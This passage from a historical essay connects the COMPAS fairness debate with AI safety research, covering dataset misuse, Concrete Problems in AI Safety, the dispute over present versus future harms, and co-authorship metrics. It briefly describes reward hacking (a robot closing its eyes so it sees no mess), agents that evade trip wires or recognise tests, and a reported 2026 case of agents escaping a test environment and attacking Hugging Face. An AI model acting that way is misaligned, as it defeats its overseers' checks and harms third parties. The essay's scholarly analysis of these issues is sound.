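Some of the resulting mistakes were basic. In several manuscripts submitted to leading conferences, researchers treated a high-risk label as the outcome a defendant would want, because the data codes it as the "positive" result. Others counted "granted bail" as a good outcome, although many defendants cannot afford bail and stay in jail. The two-year follow-up period caused a less obvious problem. A pretrial tool is supposed to predict what happens before a case ends, but ProPublica's outcome includes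 arrests made after the case had closed.

The same number in the file can also mean different things for different people. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, who had been a public defender in New Orleans. She learned little from seeing three past arrests on a Black man's record, because police there arrested Black men for trivial things all the time, but she saw three arrests on a white man's record as a serious warning. A researcher who knows only the column heading "prior arrests" would miss this difference.

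Bao and colleagues attribute the reliance on the Broward file to the way computer scientists publish. Reviewers may ask for another experiment, and researchers then have less than a week to run it. Getting court records from an agency can take months or years, so they download the Broward file. Once an influential paper has used a dataset, later papers have to use it too, because reviewers may reject a method that hasn't been compared with earlier ones. Researchers who study the weaknesses of proxies were therefore using a convenient test as a proxy for progress in real courts.

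ProPublica's file is rather small even for a purely technical test. *WCLD* (2023) raised this concern and introduced a larger dataset from Wisconsin courts. If a researcher trained a model on 70 percent of ProPublica's Black and white defendants and tested it on the rest, the test group would include about 540 Black and 450 white people who did not reoffend. With COMPAS's error rates, the gap between the two groups' false positive rates would be 21 points, give or take 6. A new method that seems to narrow the gap by 3 points might do so only because of which people happened to be in the test group. Comparing both methods on the same people removes only some of that uncertainty.

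The criticism changed what some researchers wrote more than which data they used. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the objections and presents its COMPAS results only as a technical comparison with earlier work. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) concludes that the COMPAS dataset was extremely useful for drawing attention to fairness but has clear limits as an all-purpose benchmark. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* still uses the dataset as a case study, ten years after ProPublica released it.

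Bao and colleagues object to some uses of the file, but not to work that studies a particular tool or dataset in its own right, such as ProPublica's article and Barenstein's correction. For testing a general method, they would often prefer a well-designed simulation, in which the researcher at least knows the true answers.

### A cleaning robot in an office

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared on 21 June 2016, 29 days after "Machine Bias". Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, announced it on Google's research blog and called most earlier discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative". He and his co-authors wanted problems that people could study with existing machine learning systems. They illustrated five of them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

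| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out things people want, because it can't keep asking them |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet to see what happens |
| Distributional shift | Use methods it learned in a factory that are dangerous in an office |

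The first two problems arise because designers chose the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is a problem when designers have a good way to judge the robot's work but lack the resources to use it often. The last two can occur even with the right objective, because the robot has to learn by trying things and may work in conditions that differ from those it learned in.

Much of this applies to risk scores. Arrest is a flawed objective, and the Wisconsin court worried that nobody had tested COMPAS on the state's own population, which is a concern about distributional shift. But Amodei and colleagues never mention COMPAS, recidivism or ProPublica. They mention fairness in their introduction and again near the end, where a list of related subjects includes one question about it, with six references: "How can we make sure ML systems don't discriminate?"

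The timing partly explains this silence. They could have added "Machine Bias", since their reference list includes web pages they consulted on 13 June, three weeks after it came out, but they had probably written most of the text before then. They described fairness research as urgent and expected it to overlap with their own subject.

They also avoided focusing on superintelligence. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, which often led to imprecise speculation. They did consider some longer-term problems, however. One proposal was to plant "trip wires", weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, to expose any agent that exploited them. They warned that a capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it. Testers now face a similar difficulty with models that recognise a test.

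### People who worked on both subjects

*Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (2020), by Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung of the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, explicitly treats biased risk tools as an alignment problem. It cites both "Machine Bias" and a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of very advanced AI. It defines value alignment as designing systems that achieve their specific objectives while respecting society's broader values, and counts fairness among those values, along with privacy and safety.

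Osoba and colleagues mainly argue that nobody can align a risk tool in isolation. They map criminal justice as a series of decisions, from pretrial detention through sentencing and treatment to parole, each of which affects the ones after it. In the Pennsylvania child-welfare case, the software was more accurate than existing practice, but staff overrode it more often than its mistakes justified. Their other example is predictive policing, in which software sends patrols where police have recorded crime. This creates a feedback loop that begins before any case reaches court. They conclude that the goal should be a just system, and that a perfectly aligned tool does not guarantee one.

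Both of their main examples come from fairness research. They took a vocabulary from alignment research, and a reason to consider several values together, but little of their method. They criticise alignment researchers for focusing on individual machines and for assuming that there is one correct set of values to discover. They argue that when people disagree about values, someone has to combine their preferences or negotiate a compromise.

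Peter Eckersley, who worked at the Partnership on AI, also connected the subjects. In 2019, the Partnership published its report on risk tools, and Eckersley used the fairness proofs to argue for uncertain objectives.

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) brought the two subjects to a much larger audience. Christian begins with systems already in use and devotes a chapter to fairness, where he tells the COMPAS story and explains the impossibility proofs. In later chapters he explains how machines learn from rewards, from imitation and from uncertainty about what people want. This order suggests that a biased score and a disobedient superintelligence are versions of the same problem, although a reader can accept his account of each without believing that.

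The book pleased readers in the alignment community, including some who had expected to dislike it. They welcomed its attention to working technology after years of abstract argument. At least one reader was ready to object that the COMPAS chapter left out the case in the tool's favour, then found that case a few pages later. Fairness researchers left less of a record of their reactions. Christian later signed a public statement by members of the FAccT community, which suggests he was on good terms with them but doesn't show what they thought of the book.

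Some researchers carried work directly from one field to the other. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik et al., 2023) brought the subject of AI agents to FAccT. Its co-author Lauro Langosco had led the experiment on the game agent that ran past its coin. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long report on moral questions about AI, in turn borrows the cleaning robot from alignment research to explain side effects and unsafe exploration.

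### The quarrel over present and future harms

The argument over priorities dates from 2016, the year *Concrete Problems* was published. That summer, Ariel Conn (2016) of the Future of Life Institute watched four White House symposia on AI and noticed how often researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

Writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky make the case for putting future harms first. They argue that a superintelligent system could permanently disempower or kill humanity. On this view, even a small probability of that outcome deserves great effort. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, far more than anyone attributes to bail software.

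Critics answer that nobody can measure the one in a thousand, while people are in jail now because of a score. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, has accused effective altruism of promoting a dangerous form of AI safety. That movement funds much of the work on extreme AI risks. The researcher Sasha Luccioni argued in a 2023 talk that AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons people think. Roytburg and Miller, who later measured the division between the fields, call this the distraction argument, the claim that speculation about extinction takes money, talent and attention away from harms that fall mostly on marginalised people.

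They also describe the scoping argument, a complaint from engineers that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. That complaint is hard to apply to the COMPAS dispute, in which researchers turned fairness into equations within months. Laufer and colleagues make the opposite criticism, that fairness research is too mathematical.

The quarrel became much more public in 2023. Two months after the open letter calling for a pause, prominent researchers and company leaders signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A few weeks later, FAccT's leaders published their own statement, which had more than 150 signatories when VentureBeat reported on it. In October, Human Rights Watch (2023) joined 86 other organisations in asking Congress to concentrate on AI's current effects. The next month, civil society participants at Britain's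 AI Safety Summit asked governments to put well-established harms first, in a statement published by the AI Now Institute.

Researchers from both fields signed the FAccT statement, which doesn't fit the idea of two hostile camps. Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Abeba Birhane and Arvind Narayanan, all known for work on present harms, signed it. So did Andrew Critch, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Roman Yampolskiy, who study the control of advanced AI, and David Krueger, who had also signed the extinction statement. They could agree because the statement called for policy based on existing research, covered AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", and did not require signers to rank the harms.

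Others have rejected the division. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in 2019 that near-term and long-term concerns are connected, because the rules and habits people adopt for today's systems will affect how they handle later ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh also signed the FAccT statement.

Researchers can partly test the distraction argument. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it does not settle whether foundations with fixed budgets or students choosing careers, who face a real choice between the two subjects, give up one for the other.

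Events have also weakened the division. In 2016, an AI system breaking out of its test environment was a hypothetical future harm, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents did this and attacked Hugging Face, and a company had to clean up afterward.

### Counting joint papers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how far apart the fields are. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model remove irrelevant results. That left 6,442 papers, which they sorted by whether the terms came from one list or both:

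| | Only safety | Only ethics | Mixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with at least two papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

They then linked co-authors and found that 83.1 percent of the links joined people in the same category, which they describe as a deep structural divide.

The figure exaggerates the divide because the definitions produce some of it. Suppose Ana has written only safety papers and Ben only ethics papers, and they write one together. If it counts as safety, Ben's record becomes mixed; if it counts as ethics, Ana's does; if it counts as mixed, both do. Two authors with unmixed records in opposite fields can therefore never have a joint paper, however well the fields cooperate. Roytburg and Miller checked their result against randomly shuffled labels, but those labels have no connection to what people wrote, so the check does not remove this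 effect.

They also found that the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Most networks of scientists depend on a few very productive people, and this one seems to do so only slightly more than chance would predict.

Chains of co-authorship provide better evidence. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety authors and ethics authors could be connected to each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were assigned at random. The definitions of the two groups lower this figure too, but longer chains offer more ways to connect authors despite them. The fields do seem to be separate, though less than the headline figure implies. Half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

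Co-authorship also can't show who read whose work, because a safety researcher may take an idea from a fairness paper without meeting the person who wrote it. The study leaves out preprints and company reports, where alignment researchers publish much of their work, and it begins four years after the events of 2016.

### Borrowed and independent ideas

The similarities between the COMPAS dispute and alignment research make it tempting to say that one led to the other. But people who face similar problems often reach similar ideas separately. A claim of influence needs more, such as a citation, a shared author or an acknowledged debt. The record is mixed:

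| Idea in alignment research | Where it came from | Taken from fairness research? |
|---|---|---|
| A measure can fail once it becomes a target | Economics, from work on British monetary policy | No |
| Feedback loops | Online advertising | No |
| Failure in unfamiliar conditions | Statistics, econometrics and speech recognition | No |
| Uncertain objectives, in Eckersley's version | Population ethics and the fairness proofs | Partly |
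| Alignment of whole institutions, in Osoba and colleagues' version | Studies of child-welfare and police software | Yes |
| Model cards | A 2019 paper at the fairness conference | Yes |

The references in *Concrete Problems* support the first three answers. For Goodhart's law, the paper cites the economist Charles Goodhart and describes a robot that is rewarded for using bleach and so pours it down the drain. Its example of a feedback loop is an advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular still. Both sources are older than the COMPAS dispute. Predictive policing would have been an equally good example, so its absence suggests that Amodei and colleagues were not drawing on the criminal justice debate.

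Both fields drew some techniques from a common source. Amodei and colleagues suggested using adversarial training to stop an agent from learning how its reward works. In adversarial training, one network is trained to recover a piece of information from another, which learns to hide it. They took the idea from research on adapting models to new kinds of data. Fairness researchers were already adapting similar methods to hide race or sex from a model.

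The clearest example of what alignment work borrowed from fairness research is the model card, a short document describing what a model is for, how its developers tested it, and how well it works for different groups of people. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed model cards at the fairness conference in 2019. AI companies now publish much longer versions with their new models, including results of tests for cheating, deception and dangerous abilities. OpenAI acknowledged model cards as an inspiration in the safety document it released with GPT-4 in 2023.

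Even this influence came more from the fairness community than from the argument over COMPAS. Mitchell and her colleagues called for separate results by group, a demand familiar to anyone who had followed ProPublica's dispute with Northpointe. But that dispute was only one of several reasons for the demand. They also drew heavily on research into face analysis, in which Buolamwini and Gebru had found that commercial software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men.
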